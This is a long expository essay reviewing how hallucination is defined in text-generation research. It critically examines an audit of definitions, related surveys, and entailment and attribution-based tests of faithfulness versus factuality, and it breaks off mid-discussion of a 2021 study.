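# The attributes used to define hallucination in text generation

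## What hallucination means in text generation

In research on text generation, a hallucination is output that is wrong or has no basis, often in a fluent sentence. A familiar example is a chatbot citing a court case that never took place. Researchers have not agreed on a much more exact definition. A common starting point is the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), which defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". What counts as the source depends on the task.

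### The tasks and their sources

Text generation, or natural language generation, covers any task in which a program writes prose. In summarization, the program writes a short version of a document in new words, and the document is the source. In translation, the source is the sentence in the original language. In data-to-text generation, the source is a table or a set of database records, which the program turns into sentences. A standard exercise is to write up a basketball game from its table of scores. In dialogue, the source is the conversation so far, together with any background sentences the designers supply.

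The source is harder to identify for open questions, where a user simply asks something. Ji and colleagues treat world knowledge as the source in this case. In practice, many question-answering systems retrieve several documents and then write an answer from them, and the documents may repeat or contradict one another. A chatbot that answers only from what it learned in training has no source text.

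The tasks also differ in how much departure from the source people tolerate, so the same added detail can be an error in a summary but normal in a chat. Ji and colleagues report very little tolerance in summarization and data-to-text, where the output is meant to convey what is in the source. They report more tolerance in casual conversation, because designers want replies that are engaging as well as faithful, and a reply that only repeated the conversation so far would be useless.

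### Claims, entailment and references

An invented example makes the basic terms easier to keep apart. Suppose a system has to write a sentence from this record:

> The Alder Street clinic opened in 2015 and has four doctors.

In one run, the system produces "The Alder Street clinic opened in 2012," which contradicts the source record. In another, it produces "The Alder Street clinic has four doctors and a pharmacy," which adds information that the record doesn't contain.

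A claim is a single statement that a reader can judge true, false or undecided. The 2012 sentence contains one claim. The pharmacy sentence contains two, one about doctors and one about a pharmacy, and separating them is useful because the record supports one more than the other.

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The record entails that the clinic has four doctors, and also that it opened before 2020, although those words don't appear in it. It entails that the claim about 2012 is false, and it neither entails nor contradicts the claim about the pharmacy. Even these simple judgments depend on an ordinary reading of the words, since a clinic could in principle open, close and open again. Researchers have nonetheless built automatic tests based on entailment, assuming that a source entails every faithful summary of it.

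The reference is whatever a checker compares the output with. So far, it has been the record. Suppose the clerk who typed the record got the year wrong and left out the pharmacy, and someone who walks to Alder Street finds a plaque dated 2012 and a pharmacy on the ground floor. If the reference is the facts of the world instead of the record, every claim in the same two sentences is true.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, base their account on this dependence. They start with an example in which a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarization might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues therefore want every evaluation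 to specify a "reference world model", the structure that determines what is true, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown. If C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, and T(x, c) is the status of a claim c given the input x, then y contains a hallucination exactly when T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y).

Under that formula, with the record as the reference, the 2012 sentence is a hallucination and the pharmacy sentence is not, because the record leaves open whether it is true. The usual rule in summarization is stricter. As Ji and colleagues give it, a summary is hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document, so the pharmacy sentence would count too. The two rules agree only if we also assume that the record describes the clinic completely, so that a pharmacy missing from the record does not exist.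 Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption in their summarization example, stipulating that the article is complete and authoritative.

### How the word came into use

The word "hallucination" entered computing as the name of something useful. In the Caltech doctoral thesis *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) set out to design a neural network that would clean up noisy fingerprint images. He wanted the network first to produce clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input, a stage he called "hallucination". This stage was meant to give the network the right set of outputs before working out which one a particular smudged print should produce.

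Histories of the term usually begin later, with image enhancement. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) described a program that enlarged the tiny faces in surveillance pictures. It learned from a collection of photographs what fine detail tends to occur at each spot on a face seen from the front, and used that to turn a 12 by 16 pixel image into one of 96 by 128. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," they wrote, and they were describing a success. They pointed out that the program recovered eyes and eyebrows for which the input held almost no evidence.

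The input does not support those eyebrows, just as it does not support the pharmacy on Alder Street. Baker and Kanade could count the eyebrows as a gain because they measured error against the original high-resolution photograph, and on faces their method came much closer to it than standard interpolation did. The method fills in detail from learned expectations, and it did worse than interpolation on a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, that did not fit those expectations.

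Both Ji and colleagues and Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, trace the term to Baker and Kanade's paper. Mjolsness's thesis is fourteen years older. (NLP is natural language processing, the field to which text generation belongs.)

The word "hallucination" came to be applied to generated text through a blog post. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) trained a small network on about 96 megabytes of Wikipedia to predict the next character, then used it to generate text. One sample contained a Yahoo web address, which Karpathy said "doesn't actually exist, the model just hallucinated it". Another had valid markup but made-up time stamps and identification numbers. He wrote about the output with delight, admiring how well the model closed its parentheses.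 The address already combined correct form with invented content, the combination that later made the word catch on, but the network was not summarizing or translating a source, so the address could be wrong only about the world.

In machine translation research, "hallucination" came to mean a fault. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, showed that translation systems can produce output "completely untethered from the source material", called these translations hallucinations, and warned that they seriously undermine users' trust. This meaning was narrow, covering only translations completely unrelated to the original. Work on summarization then widened it. According to Liu and colleagues, a single unsupported phrase could now count as a hallucination, even if it was true. When language models became good enough to answer questions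 without a document, many researchers began to use the word for fluent but factually wrong statements, judged against world knowledge, often left implicit, instead of a source. Most recently, researchers have extended the term to agents, models that act over many steps, whose actions can be unfaithful to their instructions or to what they have observed.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 spread the term "hallucination" beyond computer science. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for papers from January 2013 to October 2023 and collected 333 records with a definition of AI hallucination. They found hardly any definitions from outside computer science before ChatGPT. Afterwards, researchers in medicine and other fields wrote their own, each shaped by the problems of their field, and the review found no consistent meaning across the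 set.

### The analogy with perception

Ji and colleagues justify the term by comparing hallucinated text with the psychological experience. They quote Blom's definition of a hallucination as something a waking person perceives without any cause outside the body, and shorten it to "an unreal perception that feels real". They argue that hallucinated text is similar because it seems fluent, natural and grounded in the context, and is hard to spot at first glance, much as a hallucination is hard to tell from other perceptions.

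Of the comparison's two attributes, being unreal and feeling real, the definition by Ji and colleagues keeps only the first. It covers text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", however the text strikes a reader, so an obviously garbled sentence qualifies as well as a smooth one. Its version of unreality is also very broad. Ji and colleagues apply the definition to a model that reproduces a real person's telephone number from its training data. The number may be accurate, but the output is unfaithful because the number does not occur in the input.

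Psychiatrists and others have objected to the analogy with human hallucination. Maleki and colleagues report that Østergaard and a co-author argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that a language model has no senses, and that its errors come from data and prompts, not from a missing stimulus. They also argued that the metaphor links a technical failing to a symptom of mental illness, which may set back efforts to reduce stigma. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) adds that human hallucinations are often symptoms of an underlying disorder, whereas a model has no awareness and its errors come from its training data and the probabilistic way it produces text.

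Some writers prefer "confabulation", the medical term for false memories that a patient reports without meaning to deceive. Maleki and colleagues note that this word also has psychiatric associations, and they lean toward terms such as "fabrication".

These are good reasons to be careful with the word, but a new name would not settle which outputs it covers. One definition of confabulation in the review by Maleki and colleagues is a response that sounds plausible but is incorrect. Like the analogy, this definition combines how the text seems with what is wrong with it.

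### The attributes and the puzzle they set

Definitions of hallucination draw on a small stock of attributes, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues extracted from a set of 103 papers and sorted into two groups. The attributes in one group describe how the text reads:

- Fluency is how grammatical and natural the text is, apart from whether it is true. "The Alder Street clinic opened in 2012" is entirely fluent.
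- Plausibility is how believable the content seems. A clinic with a pharmacy is more plausible than a clinic with a ski slope.
- Confidence, in most definitions, is how sure the wording sounds, so that "perhaps it opened in 2012" shows less of it than "it opened in 2012".

The attributes in the other group describe what is wrong:

- Unfaithful output fails to agree with its source.
- An intrinsic error, in the commonest definition, contradicts the source, as the year 2012 does.
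- An extrinsic error, in the commonest definition, is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as the pharmacy.
- Non-factual output conflicts with the facts of the world, whatever is in the source.
- Nonsensical output lacks a coherent meaning in its context, as in "The clinic opened four doctors in the pharmacy of 2015."

Fluency, plausibility and confidence are normally desirable in writing, but they appear alongside faults in definitions of hallucination. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (Yan, Meng and Zhou, 2022), for example, describes hallucinated translations as "fluent sentences but barely related to source inputs". Fluent errors do more harm because readers notice garbled sentences but pass over smooth ones. That danger doesn't mean an output must be fluent to be a hallucination, and such a requirement is hard to reconcile with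 a definition that also includes nonsense.

In machine translation, the most widely used definition of hallucination is output that is unfaithful to the input, but some researchers also require the output to be fluent, according to *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023). Suppose a system turns the Alder Street record into "2012 clinic the opened is Alder." This is a hallucination under the wider definition, because the year is wrong, but not under the narrower one, because the sentence isn't fluent. If engineers improved only the system's grammar, so that it made the same number of content errors but in fluent sentences, its hallucination rate would stay the same under the wider definition and rise under the narrower one.

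## The audit that identified the attributes

The list of attributes comes from the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, who coded what each paper in their set meant by hallucination. They also surveyed 171 researchers and practitioners. Later papers often cite the audit for its conclusion that the field has no agreed definition. Its numbers support that conclusion, though less firmly than they first seem to, and its definitions of two attributes make the coding hard to interpret.

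### Choosing and coding the papers

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the main conferences and journals in computational linguistics, for papers released up to April 19, 2024. Their keywords included "hallucination", "fabrication" and "confabulations". The search returned 164 papers. The team dropped those that were not about hallucination or mentioned it only in passing, and kept 103.

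They coded these papers by iterative thematic analysis, a qualitative research method in which readers label whatever recurs in a body of text and revise the labels as they reread. They used one set of labels to sort the papers by task and another to mark the attributes that recur in definitions. At least three people independently reviewed the coding, but the paper does not report how often they agreed.

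Only 44 of the 103 papers (43%) defined hallucination. Since 87 measured it in some way, at least 43 measured it without defining it. This is probably the audit's most useful finding, because it doesn't depend on how anyone coded the attributes.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that 29 of the 103 papers, which they give as 27% (it is 28%), follow an established framework, and that the rest "either loosely define the term or devise new definitions". That leaves 74 papers, but 59 of the 103 don't define the term at all. If the 29 are all among the 44 that do, as the wording suggests, only 15 papers wrote loose or new definitions, and two thirds of the papers with a definition took it from earlier work. On these numbers, missing definitions are a much bigger problem than loose or new ones.

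The share of work that lacks a definition also depends on which papers are sampled. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) screened 12,418 papers published in major NLP venues from 2019 to 2024 and found 1,405 that mentioned hallucination. They narrowed these to 61 papers containing 64 evaluations in which people judged text for hallucinations. Five of the 64 evaluations (8%) lacked a definition, compared with 57% in the audit. Part of the gap must come from the selection, since researchers who ask people to mark hallucinations have to tell them what to look for. Part may come from a looser standard, because they recorded "even the most vague statements". Their count of 1,405 papers also suggests that the audit covered a small part of the literature, even allowing for the different dates and venues.

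### The eight attributes

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues define the attributes in a table, which reads as follows in slightly shortened form:

| Attribute | Definition in the audit |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Errors of syntax and meaning in the sentence |
| Plausibility | How far the text appears factually incorrect or unbelievable in its context |
| Confidence | Absence of qualifiers that express uncertainty |
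| Intrinsic | Output that contradicts the source or input |
| Extrinsic | Output that one cannot verify from the source or input |
| Non-factual | Inconsistent with facts in the real world |
| Unfaithfulness | Inconsistent with the prompt or context, so that the meaning departs from the intended one |
| Nonsensical | Lacking logical meaning or coherence in context; also covers readability |

The running text lists only seven attributes, leaving out non-factual. This looks like an oversight, because the paper later uses non-factuality to describe how research on dialogue and captioning defines hallucination.

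The table's first two definitions are also reversed. It defines fluency as the presence of errors and plausibility as seeming wrong, so a high degree of either is a defect. Confidence keeps its ordinary meaning, so a high degree of it only means that the prose sounds assured.

Most definitions that mention these qualities attribute them to hallucinated text. One that the audit quotes describes "plausible-sounding but unfaithful or nonsensical information". In the appendix to the review by Maleki and colleagues, at least five definitions from 2017 to 2021 call the hallucinated text fluent. A few definitions instead describe text that lacks these qualities, as the table does. For example, González Corbelle and colleagues, writing about data-to-text generation in 2022, included incoherent text. A coding scheme ought to distinguish the two kinds of definition.

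Whether the audit's scheme did so depends on how the coders read their own table, which the paper does not explain. Suppose one coder follows the table's wording and ticks "fluency" only when a definition mentions errors of syntax or meaning. A second coder goes by the name of the attribute and ticks "fluency" whenever a definition brings up how well formed the text is, in either direction. They would code four simple definitions like this:

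| Definition of hallucination | Coder who follows the wording | Coder who goes by the name |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent but unfaithful | unfaithful | fluency, unfaithful |
| Ungrammatical and unfaithful | fluency, unfaithful | fluency, unfaithful |
| Plausible-sounding but unfaithful or nonsensical | unfaithful, nonsensical | plausibility, unfaithful, nonsensical |
| Unfaithful or nonsensical | unfaithful, nonsensical | unfaithful, nonsensical |

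Both coders find three combinations in four definitions, but they merge different pairs. The first coder drops the requirement that the text sound plausible. The second gives the same code to two definitions that cover opposite kinds of text. The total alone does not show that the coders disagreed.

The reversed definitions also overlap with other rows. Text that "appears factually incorrect" is close to non-factual text, and errors of meaning are close to nonsense, whose definition already includes readability. A coder could assign either attribute, or both, to the same phrase.

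The authors may well have coded sensibly and only worded the table badly. Elsewhere they use the word in its normal sense, writing that dialogue systems have to balance "conversational fluency with factual consistency".

### Differences between tasks

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues sorted the papers into seven groups and described which attributes each group emphasizes:

| Task | Papers | Attributes in its definitions |
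|---|---|---|
| Conversational AI | 38 | Fluency, non-factual, intrinsic, extrinsic |
| Summarization | 16 | Mainly intrinsic and extrinsic; sometimes unfaithfulness |
| Data-to-text | 14 | Intrinsic and extrinsic |
| Machine translation | 12 | Mostly extrinsic; rarely intrinsic |
| Image and video captioning | 8 | Intrinsic, extrinsic, non-factual |
| Data augmentation (making extra training data) | 8 | Often no explicit definition |
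| Miscellaneous, such as factuality detection | 7 | Non-factual, intrinsic, extrinsic, unfaithfulness, nonsensical |

The pattern mostly depends on what each task's output can be checked against. In summarization and data-to-text, the definitions distinguish ways of departing from the source. People also expect a dialogue system to be right about the world, so the definitions for dialogue include non-factuality. However, the audit summarizes each group in prose and doesn't report how many papers mention each attribute. The groups also overlap, with one paper by Xiao and Wang listed in the appendix under both conversational AI and captioning.

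The entry for machine translation is the least convincing. From the emphasis on extrinsic errors, the authors infer that translation researchers care less about style. That doesn't follow, since a translation can add unsupported content whether or not it is well written. The inference also fits poorly with Maleki and colleagues' finding that translation researchers described hallucinations as "fluent but irrelevant" and "fluent but inadequate", and in one case as "abnormal and unrelated". The reversed table might explain the discrepancy. A coder looking for syntax errors would find none in a definition that calls the translation fluent, and so would record no interest in fluency.

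### Thirty-one combinations

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report 31 unique frameworks, each a different combination of attributes. Eight attributes allow 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty combinations, so the papers used about 12% of them.

That percentage is a poor measure of agreement, because the number of papers also limits how many combinations can appear. If the combinations come from the 44 papers with a definition, there could be at most 44, and 31 is a lot. So many combinations are hard to reconcile with the 29 papers that follow established frameworks. Even if the other 15 definitions were all different, those 29 papers would have to contain 16 more combinations. Either they follow a surprising number of frameworks, or the coders counted partial restatements of one framework as separate combinations.

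The combinations may instead come from all 103 papers. The authors write that each paper defines hallucination by some combination of the attributes, but they also counted 59 that don't define it. If the combinations do come from all 103, the coders must have inferred many of them from how a paper used the word. The authors put their annotations in a public repository, but the paper gives no rule for counting combinations.

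The total also depends on how finely one divides the attributes. In the most common definition, intrinsic and extrinsic errors are the two ways output can be unfaithful to a source. One author may write "unfaithful", another "intrinsic or extrinsic", and a third all three words, but all would count the same errors. Three attributes have 2³ − 1 = 7 non-empty combinations, so the single idea of unfaithfulness to a source can appear as seven frameworks, or fourteen if some authors add that the text is fluent. Merging the three attributes into one would leave six attributes and 63 possible combinations. Some of the 31 frameworks would probably merge as well, but the published total isn't enough to tell how many.

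The opposite error, giving the same code to definitions that differ, is just as likely. The definition "plausible-sounding but unfaithful or nonsensical" requires an output to be plausible and either unfaithful or nonsensical, but the code only lists the three attributes. A definition that required all three at once would classify far fewer outputs as hallucinations and still receive the same code.

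Liu and colleagues argue instead that existing definitions share one underlying structure and differ only in specific choices within it, such as which reference determines the truth. This explains several of the attributes well. A paper that uses "extrinsic" and one that uses "non-factual" may define an error the same way but check the output against different references. The argument explains fluency, plausibility and confidence less well. Their formula depends only on whether a claim is false, so an author who also requires fluency disagrees with them about more than the reference.

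Counting definitions shows how often authors state what they mean and which qualities they mention, but not whether they would disagree about actual outputs. For example, the audit would list a definition covering all "unfaithful" text and one covering "intrinsic and extrinsic errors" as two frameworks. Researchers using either would call the sentence about the Alder Street clinic's pharmacy a hallucination, because the clinic's record doesn't mention a pharmacy. A researcher who counts only contradictions would not. Measuring that kind of disagreement requires applying the different definitions to the same outputs.

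### The practitioner survey

The second half of the audit is a survey. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recruited people by email, direct message and social media, and also contacted researchers at 15 universities picked at random from the top 100 in a US ranking. They received 223 responses and judged 171 of them complete and usable. About three quarters of the respondents worked in academia and a fifth in industry.

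The published percentages, however, fit 162 people rather than 171. For example, the 2.47% reported as working in both academia and industry is 4 people out of 162, but not a whole number out of 171. The 68.52% whose work relates directly to AI or NLP comes to 111 people out of 162. That leaves 51, the number of non-specialists whose answers the paper discusses separately in an appendix. So nearly a third of these practitioners seem not to have specialized in AI. The paper does not account for the other nine of the 171 respondents.

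In one question, the authors asked people to define hallucination in their own words. They coded the answers with the attributes they had taken from the literature and found 12 frameworks. Most answers concerned factuality and faithfulness to the input, with less attention to whether an error was intrinsic or extrinsic. One academic described hallucination as "when the model confidently states something that is not true". The 51 non-specialists mostly mentioned non-factual content and misinformation, though some mentioned bias, incomplete answers and nonsense that looks good.

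This emphasis makes sense for people whose main experience is with chatbots. Two thirds of respondents used text generation models at least once a day. People often ask chatbots questions without supplying a document, so the answers can only be checked against the facts. By contrast, Schmidtová and colleagues found that most evaluations run by researchers checked output against the source, and that only seven papers used external knowledge.

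The smaller number of frameworks among practitioners (12, against 31 in papers) does not show that practitioners agree more than papers do. Their answers were probably shorter than the definitions in papers, and shorter answers include fewer attributes. The respondents were also mostly describing one kind of system, while the papers cover seven kinds of task. The coders reused their existing list of attributes, so they were unlikely to find one in the survey that the papers lack.

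In answer to a yes-or-no question, more than 92% of respondents considered hallucinations a weakness. About 12% connected hallucination with creativity, for instance in storytelling, and one wrote that hallucinations are "just what is needed for models to be creative". No question asked about creativity, so more might have agreed if asked. If the two figures have the same base, they add up to more than 100%, so at least a few people held both views. The 12% figure depends on how someone read the open answers, and an earlier version of the paper, *Confidently Nonsensical?* by Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), reports about 10% with the same 171 usable responses.

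The survey didn't include the general public, whose views the authors left for future work. Even so, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites the audit as evidence of a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how affected users experience it. The survey is at most indirect evidence of that gap, since nearly all its respondents were researchers or worked in industry.

### A wider review of definitions

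Maleki and colleagues also found inconsistent usage, in a very different set of texts. They started with 3,753 records, many from medical databases. Of the 333 they kept, 88 concerned academia and 82 health, together just over half. Only 19 concerned summarization and 4 translation. Their review mainly covers people in other fields who had begun to use text generators or worry about them, while the audit mainly covers the researchers who build and test them. Together, the two studies are better evidence of inconsistent usage than either would be alone.

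The review can't show how common missing definitions are, because it kept only records that included a definition. Its searches also varied. Google Scholar returned 17,000 records for "AI hallucination", too many to read, so the authors restricted that search to exact phrases and got 89. NLP papers often use "hallucination" without "AI", so a search for the longer phrase would miss many of them.

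Some entries depend heavily on the reviewers' interpretation. These include definitions that a paper gives "by inference from a referenced paper", and a 2017 remark by Koehn and Knowles that translation output can be fluent but entirely unrelated to the input, which the review interprets as describing a form of hallucination. The appendix restates each definition in a standard form beginning with "AI hallucination", which makes the entries easy to compare but can make a passing observation look like a formal definition.

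To compare fields, Maleki and colleagues grouped the papers by application and used ChatGPT 3.5 to extract the key points of each group's definitions. The summaries are much alike. Most mention accuracy and fidelity, and they range from "deviating from established knowledge" to "nonsensical". They include no attribute counts, so they can't be compared with the audit's 31 combinations. The appendix is more useful because readers can code the definitions there themselves.

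### Fabrication, confabulation and other names

Both works also looked at what people would prefer to call the phenomenon. The best-known result is the audit's finding that 40.46% of respondents preferred "fabrication", but it's unclear what total this percentage is based on.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that 54.32% of respondents (88 of 162) either preferred "hallucination" or had no other term to offer. They then write that "among the remaining responses, 40.46% of participants" mentioned fabrication, which could mean 40.46% of the remaining 74 people or of all respondents. The first reading gives about 30 people, or 19% of everyone who answered, and the second gives about 65. No whole number of people out of 74, 162 or 171 gives exactly 40.46%, so the base can't be determined from the percentage.

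The smaller number seems more likely because it fits the phrase "among the remaining responses" and leaves room for the other suggestions. If 65 people had chosen "fabrication", only nine would remain to cover the "few" who chose "confabulation" and at least six more terms, including "overconfidence", "cognitive gap" and "randomness". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, repeat the 40.46% without stating what it is a percentage of, which makes the preference look about twice as common as it probably was.

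The question may have raised the number by giving "fabrications, confabulations, etc." as examples when it asked whether people had an alternative term in mind. The 54.32% doesn't show that most respondents support the word "hallucination", because it combines people who like the word with people who had nothing else to suggest.

Respondents' reasons are more informative than the percentages. One preferred "fabrication" because "hallucination" makes AI seem human, with human senses. Another objected that "fabrication" suggests intent, and chose "confabulation" because it means a false memory without deceit.

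Maleki and colleagues collected further alternatives from the literature, including "delusion", "factual errors" and "mistakes, blunders, falsehoods". They judged "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalization" viable. These terms refer to different things. "Fabrication" describes the output. "Stochastic parroting" describes a supposed cause, the repetition of patterns from the training data without understanding. "Hasty generalization" is a fault of reasoning, drawing too strong a claim from too little data, so it does not describe the error of a system that reads 2015 in the clinic's record and writes 2012.

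Even "fabrication" has more than one meaning in the audit's table. One definition requires the text to sound plausible and be inaccurate, while another covers text that is cogent but "not necessarily true", which would include a correct answer the system had no grounds for.

One NLP researcher surveyed for the audit would call a conflict with the instructions or context an "inconsistency" and keep "hallucination" for factual errors. Under that scheme, the wrong year in the clinic sentence is an inconsistency when judged against the record, and a hallucination only if the clinic actually opened in another year.

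## Unfaithfulness and its relation to factual error

The NLP researcher who wanted separate words for conflicts with the context and for factual errors was asking for a distinction that the field already has. Faithfulness is the agreement of an output with its source, and factuality is its agreement with the facts of the world. (In research on explanations "faithful" means something else, that an explanation reflects how the model really reached its answer.)

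An output can have either quality without the other, which makes four cases. Suppose again that the Alder Street clinic, which has four doctors and opened in 2015 according to its record, really opened in 2012 and has a pharmacy that the clerk left out:

| Output | Faithful to the record? | True of the clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| "The clinic has four doctors." | Yes | Yes |
| "The clinic opened in 2015." | Yes | No |
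| "The clinic has a pharmacy." | No | Yes |
| "The clinic has six doctors." | No | No |

The sentence about 2015 is the easiest to overlook, because the system followed its source and the clerk made the mistake. Research on summarization often leaves this case out. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), for example, assumes that the source and world knowledge never contradict each other. Most published examples are both unfaithful and false. In one from the survey by Ji and colleagues, the summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, but the source article gives 2019.

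### Faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination

Ji and colleagues call faithfulness an antonym of hallucination because any method that makes output more faithful also reduces hallucination. Their survey could therefore include research published under either term.

This doesn't fit well with their own definition, which covers text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful". If all nonsense is unfaithful, the word "nonsensical" adds nothing. If some nonsense is hallucination without being unfaithful, then faithfulness is the opposite of hallucination only for text that means something. For example, the output "Clinic of the four the opened" makes no claim, so someone checking it claim by claim against the record would find nothing unfaithful.

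The word "fact" causes a different confusion. Ji and colleagues point out that Dong and colleagues judge factual correctness against the source, which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) uses "factual consistency" in much the same way, requiring a text to agree with its grounding text (the paper's name for the source) whether or not the text is true of the real world. By that standard, "The clinic opened in 2015" is factually consistent although it is false, and a sentence giving the true year is factually inconsistent. A "factual consistency" score in a summarization paper may therefore not measure real-world accuracy.

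Ji and colleagues distinguish unfaithfulness from factual error. They follow *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which treats facts as world knowledge.

### Testing faithfulness by entailment

To measure faithfulness, researchers usually split the output into claims, decide whether the source entails each one, and combine the results. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the strictest version as a formula. With C(y) again standing for the claims in an output y, and S for the source,

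y is unfaithful exactly when S ⊭ c for at least one c in C(y),

where S ⊭ c means that the source does not entail the claim. This is the usual rule in summarization, under which "The clinic has four doctors and a pharmacy" fails because of the pharmacy.

A researcher could instead report the share of claims that the source supports, which is one half for that sentence. The choice matters most for long outputs. If each text contains fifty claims and each claim has an independent 98% chance of being faithful, an average of 98% of the claims in a text are faithful, but only about 36% of the texts pass the strict rule (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

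Splitting a summary into sentences can also hide errors. A source may support two sentences separately but not what they imply together, for instance if the summary reverses the order of events or moves a pronoun so that it refers to the wrong person. For this reason, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, had people judge whole summaries.

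The judge of entailment can be a person, a model trained to recognize entailment, or a general language model with written instructions. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025), for example, instructs a language model to answer "unfaithful" if a summary contradicts the document or includes information "not present or implied by the document". The model decides how much the document implies.

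### Attribution to identified sources

Rashkin and colleagues at Google developed a more careful standard for human judges, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A system has to supply a passage P along with its sentence s. The sentence is attributable if a "generic hearer" would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". A chatbot that answers without giving a source fails this standard, even if its answer is true.

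For many sentences, judges have to recover the complete statement, which linguists call an explicature, from the context before they can apply this test. For example, in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, a system answers "he was 25 years old". The complete statement is that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. A passage that gives his birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports that statement, although judges have to calculate his age from the dates.

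Annotators first read the output without the source and decide whether they can understand everything in it. Only if they can do they see the source and judge whether it supports all the information in the output. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, because annotators may otherwise use it to make sense of unclear text. The first stage also rejects nonsense such as "Clinic of the four the opened" as uninterpretable, so it doesn't pass as faithful.

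AIS deliberately excludes factuality, so someone has to judge the source's quality separately. It also excludes relevance. When a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, one model replied with a list of bands, and the annotators marked the reply as attributable because the passage supported it.

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge 200 news summaries from each of several systems, along with 200 of the human-written summaries that researchers use as models of good output. Among the summaries they could interpret, annotators found only 54.1% of the human-written ones attributable to the article, compared with 87.2% for a system that writes its own sentences and 99.4% for one that copies sentences from the article.

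Journalists had written those summaries as highlights to accompany the articles, and sometimes relied on a picture, a headline or what readers already knew. One said that the football club Blackpool were bottom of their division, which the article did not mention. Many of the summaries that fail the test are therefore ordinary journalism, and a model trained to imitate them is given many examples of added facts.

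### Where the test breaks down

Entailment works well for details such as a year or the number of doctors, but less well for ordinary prose, where much of the meaning depends on the reader.

Vague wording causes many of the disagreements. Rashkin and colleagues compared their annotators with two experts on a small set of examples and traced most differences to vagueness in the source or the output. The experts tended to be stricter than the annotators. Even a name can be vague enough to divide annotators. One answer stated that Ann Veneman had received an award, but the passage called her only "she" and "veneman", and three of five annotators marked the answer as not attributable.

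A grammatically ambiguous summary can be faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, discuss a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is faithful if it means that she spoke after Trump's comments and after Brexit, but not if it means that Trump commented on both subjects. They list 16 types of ambiguity and argue that evaluators should set ambiguous summaries aside before scoring the rest.

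Implicature, what a speaker suggests without strictly stating it, is a particular problem for the formal test. If the record says a clinic has four doctors, it strictly entails "The clinic has two doctors," but an ordinary reader would take that sentence to mean only two. The "according to" test handles this better because Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to reject misleading wording.

Metaphor causes the opposite problem. If a summary calls the clinic "a small fish", the claim is absurd if read literally, so a checker has to replace it with something like "the clinic is small". That replacement is also vague, because a clinic with four doctors may or may not count as small.

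Support is even harder to judge when it depends on background knowledge. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus was the youngest person to wear a green jacket and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, so to them the article clearly supports the summary. Other readers would have to look that up, so there is no generic hearer whose judgment could decide whether the summary is supported.

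Ding and colleagues use a separate class, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that the document alone does not entail but that the document and world knowledge together do. They labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by several models. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinated, while an average of about 9% of sentences across the models were Out-Dependent. Forcing these sentences into "faithful" or "unfaithful" in a benchmark could change a system's error rate considerably.

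The class is broader than the golf example suggests, in which knowing what a green jacket means helps interpret the document. World knowledge alone entails every well-known truth, so the definition also covers true facts that have nothing to do with interpreting the document, such as the year the tournament began.

Whether a likely but unstated inference counts as unfaithful depends mostly on the instructions to annotators. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of novels, accepts "reasonable inference", simplified motives, broad descriptions of events, and any direct, indirect or root cause that a summary gives for an event. If a character leaves town after a quarrel, a summary may state that she left because of it. Under strict entailment, that claim would be unfaithful unless the novel established the cause. The looser rule suits fiction, where a summary without inferred motives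 would be hard to follow, but the resulting error rates are not comparable with those from a strict test.

### Whether true additions should count

The largest disagreement is about output that is unfaithful but true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how common it is. They took 800 one-sentence summaries that the model BART wrote of BBC articles and extracted 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers). Annotators checked whether the article entailed each entity in its context. If it did not, they searched Wikipedia and Google to check whether it was true.

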